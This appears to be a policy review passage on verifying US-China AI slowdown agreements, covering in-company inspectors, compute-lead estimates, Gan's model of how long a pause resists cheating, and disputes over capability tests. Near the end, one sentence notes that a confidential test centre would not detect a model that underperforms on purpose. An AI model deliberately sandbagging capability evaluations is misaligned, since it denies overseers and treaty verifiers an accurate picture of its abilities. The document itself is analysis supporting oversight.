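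Despite progress since then, the tools are still not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a December review by a writer who says he is not an expert. A treaty that paused training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a building has no power, but it is much harder to confirm that a working data centre uses only 5% of its compute for capability research. Limiting research this way would disrupt the economy less than a shutdown, but it requires technology that nobody has finished.

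### Inspectors inside the companies

Human inspectors may be able to check what machines can't. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of every computing job, but not change anything. They could also walk around the data centres and question employees, and AI tools would help them search the records.

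This is the only method discussed here that directly addresses the purpose of research. An inspector could pick out the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each is for, or check how long AI agents work without supervision. Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, think this could support a slowdown of many years while engineers develop a less intrusive method.

One objection is that no country would let its rival read its companies' secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets leak anyway, through spies, hackers and staff who change jobs. Many ideas may leak this way, but stealing a few research plans is much harder than receiving all of them every day. Their argument is also weaker for military secrets than for commercial ones, and both governments will want to use AI in their armed forces.

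The proposal is much easier to accept inside one country. Auditors already have similar access to banks, and the domestic compute floors that Lifland and colleagues propose depend on such access. The remaining difficulty is expertise, since even METR couldn't say precisely how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Inspectors don't need that precision to notice a huge undeclared training run, but they might need it to enforce a 5% limit on capability research when a company reports 4.8%.

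Inspectors also see only the companies they visit, so a government could run a secret project in another building with other staff. Choussat and Khoja rely on chip counts to prevent this. But because nobody can locate the million or so missing chips, even the most intrusive inspections could miss such a project.

### A rival without an allowance

None of these methods helps if the rival refuses to sign an agreement. The most common objection to a compute allowance in the United States is that China would continue and take the lead. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, puts the American lead at six to nine months and concludes that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

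The main reply is that China's progress depends partly on America's. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models, buy the same training data later at a lower price, and copy methods that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of this help.

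ChinaTalk's December 2026 estimates put Chinese models six to seven months behind the American frontier, and 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American ones. The larger figure is based on work by the Institute for Progress. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months if past trends hold. The institute thinks Chinese developers close about half of that gap by training on American models' answers.

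A rough calculation shows how much time the United States might lose under a compute limit. A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so if the 13 months are divided equally among them, each doubling is worth about 3.3 months. The table starts from the full 13 months and assumes that China's compute stays the same relative to what America's would have been without the limit.

| American limit on capability research | Cut in research compute | Lead lost | Lead left from compute |
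|---|---|---|---|
| Half of its present compute | 2-fold | 3 months | 10 months |
| From 64% to 15% of all compute | 4.3-fold | 7 months | 6 months |
| From 50% to 5% of all compute | 10-fold | 11 months | 2 months |

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The calculation supports this for a moderate limit. A limit of 5% would leave almost no lead, and China would close some of what remained by learning from whatever American developers still released. The figures are crude, since the ratio of 16 covers all compute, not only compute used for research, and nobody knows whether past trends will hold once AI does most of the research.

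ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes developers wait longer before releasing finished models. This probably wouldn't reduce the true American lead, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for models to learn from. But it wouldn't slow American capability research either, so it can't replace an allowance.

American companies are already trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data outsiders can harvest by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, America could slow down more without losing its lead. The defences are weakest for programming, where customers have to see what the model does, and programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

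Qian, a researcher who studies Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing down acceptable, and found that nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China drives the debate more than the measured gap does. If so, better estimates of the gap may not settle the debate, and a government could keep postponing an allowance however far ahead it was. One way to prevent this would be to write the required lead into law in advance, measured in months on a named index.

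### How long a leader can pause alone

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a rival to his model of AI development. The rival starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. Each month, the ideas it picks up close 10.6% of the remaining gap in capability.

If the leader stops, the follower learns less and less from it as the gap closes, so it takes longer to catch up than the original lag suggests. Suppose the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, that its own research proceeds at a constant speed, and that it learned *u* times as much from the leader as from its own research. The time it needs to catch up, divided by its original lag, is then

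(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

A follower that learns nothing from the leader catches up in the time it was behind. A follower that gets about 80% of its progress from the leader (*u* = 3.9) needs twice as long. In Gan's full model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

This explains why a six-month lead might allow a twelve-month pause, but it isn't independent evidence that it would. Gan took both numbers from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much the follower would have to learn from the leader for the two to be consistent. China may depend less on American ideas than that calculation requires.

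A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In the model, this takes only 0.86% of the leader's compute, because the follower makes very little progress by itself. Near that minimum, however, the follower almost catches up, and the leader has no time to react to a surprise.

### Domestic rules that raise global risk

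A rule that makes one country's developers safer can make the world less safe if a rival country that is behind keeps racing. In Gan's model, the follower does safety research only half as productively as the leader. The longer the leader takes over the final stage, the longer the follower has dangerous models of its own.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Global chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | If the danger lasts until both finish |
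|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Limits capability research to 5%, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down only to stay under a risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Does its research with older models | 87% | 97% |

The risk ceiling, which lowered the danger in Gan's model of a single developer, here raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling constrains development late, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. The rule on older models fails for the same reason. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period and leave fewer dangerous months at the end.

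This could also be a problem for Amodei's proposed speed limit, but the harm would presumably be much smaller because his wait of 60 to 90 days is far shorter than the 21-month lag in Gan's earlier simulations.

The risk also depends heavily on what happens after one country finishes, as the two columns show. The lower figures apply only if the winner can end the danger from the other side, perhaps by defending everyone against its rival's AI. If it can't, even the best domestic rule in the table leaves a risk of 86%. A country that expects the outcomes in the right-hand column has a much stronger reason to seek an agreement.

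### Why time runs out on an agreement

Suppose instead that both countries agree to pause capability research for three years while continuing safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that secretly restarts capability research after two years has far more compute than it had at the start, so it reaches the leader's level sooner. In Gan's example, the time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

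The leader has to discover the cheating and respond before that time is up. Gan gives each country invented values for the possible outcomes: 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 for a country that cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. If one country catches the other cheating in time, both return to racing. For cheating to be no better than complying, the chance of catching it in time has to be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

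If monitoring would reveal a secret programme *m* times a month on average, the chance of catching it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Achieving the same chance with a shorter *w* therefore requires a larger *m*. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m* for each country. Each country values the agreement at 2.5 and racing at 1.0, so neither will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5.

| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
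|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, and from then on at least one country would do better to refuse the monitoring and race. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point, because the pause would then end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't cooperate even at the start. Cooperation also ends earlier, at month 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart its own research after discovering a cheat.

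Month 18.9 should not be treated as a forecast, because Gan says no evidence supports the values he gives the outcomes. The result also changes a great deal when he replaces the game's risks with those of his scenario. A race at the start is then so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race too, and the follower knows this. Cooperation becomes possible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and it lasts only until month 10.4.

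The monitoring in the model also leaves a high chance that cheating succeeds. A 32% chance of detection deters a government that calculates exactly as Gan assumes, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of getting away with it. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would cost about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth in the example. The model's monitoring also never raises a false alarm, but in practice a false alarm could restart the race.

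The direction of change holds despite these doubts. If research is frozen while chips accumulate, the time to respond shrinks even though neither side's models have improved. Response time is also shorter when the rivals are more alike. A follower still six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, too fast for any agreement at Gan's normal monitoring cost.

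### Plan A's verified pause

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a much longer pause. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would stop advancing AI in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres. Developers could train models only in audited clusters and would make their research public.

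Five years is much longer than cooperation lasts in Gan's example, but Plan A has features that should make it last longer. Its building permits let compute double only once a year. In Gan's model, how fast compute grows is one of the biggest influences on how long cooperation lasts. Cooperation ends at month 18.9 when compute doubles every six months and at month 10.9 when it doubles every three, so slower growth should delay the end. A quota on chips therefore helps protect a pause in research in a way that a rule covering research alone would not.

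Cooperation also becomes more valuable if the agreement commits the follower to doing as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's example, cooperation then lasts until month 25.5. Publishing the research would make this commitment easier to check.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chips in the data centres would eventually carry software that lets either country halt them at any time. In Gan's game, a country that catches its rival cheating can only resume racing or keep waiting. The software would let it stop the rival's chips instead, which is faster and less dangerous. But it would not affect chips the rival has hidden, and a government could use it to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. The other side could do the same, so each would have a reason to hesitate.

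### Agreeing on an indicator

Under an adjustable allowance, the two countries have to agree on what each was permitted to do as well as on what each did.

In the earlier example, an allowance of 1,000 units is halved when an index of hacking skill reaches 120. Suppose American testers measure the best Chinese model at 122, Chinese testers measure it at 118, and China then uses 800 units. China is 200 units below its limit by its own measurement, but 60% above the reduced limit of 500 by the American one. An error of two points in either direction is enough to cause this dispute, even if both sides are honest.

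Testing a rival's secret model also exposes more than counting its chips, because testers have to run the model and may learn what it can do to their own country's networks. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the same problem in the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismographs couldn't always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three, partly because inspectors could also spy. The treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests. Governments might similarly drop the indicator from an AI agreement because they can't agree how to measure it.

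The confidential data centre proposed by Harack and colleagues could reduce this problem by running the test and releasing only the score. It wouldn't detect a model that underperforms on purpose, and it wouldn't help if a country submitted a weak model and withheld a strong one. But inspectors who had accounted for all the country's chips would at least know whether the country could have trained a strong model.

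The formula for setting allowances can make hiding a strong model less attractive. If each country's allowance depends on its own score, a country that hides a strong model keeps its allowance while its honest rival loses some. Basing both allowances on the highest score on either side reduces this advantage, because hiding the model preserves the rival's allowance too. China, as the follower, might object to this rule because an American breakthrough would cut its compute even if no Chinese model had improved.

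A fixed quota avoids these disputes, but it can become harder to verify over time. If the quota falls on a schedule, inspectors have to look for ever smaller sites. Gan's example also shows that the same speed of detection can become too slow during a pause, even if the pause's terms don't change. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme would find it in time at the start, when catching up takes twelve months, but not a year later, when it takes 8.6 months.

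Rival countries could start by tying the agreement to the number of registered chips, which inspectors have to check anyway. As the total rose, inspections would become more frequent or the allowance would shrink. That arrangement wouldn't respond to a dangerous discovery that needed no extra chips. Meanwhile, testers from both countries could run a capability test on each other's models for a year or two without letting the results affect any allowance. If the two teams' scores usually agreed, the governments could start using the results to adjust the agreement too.
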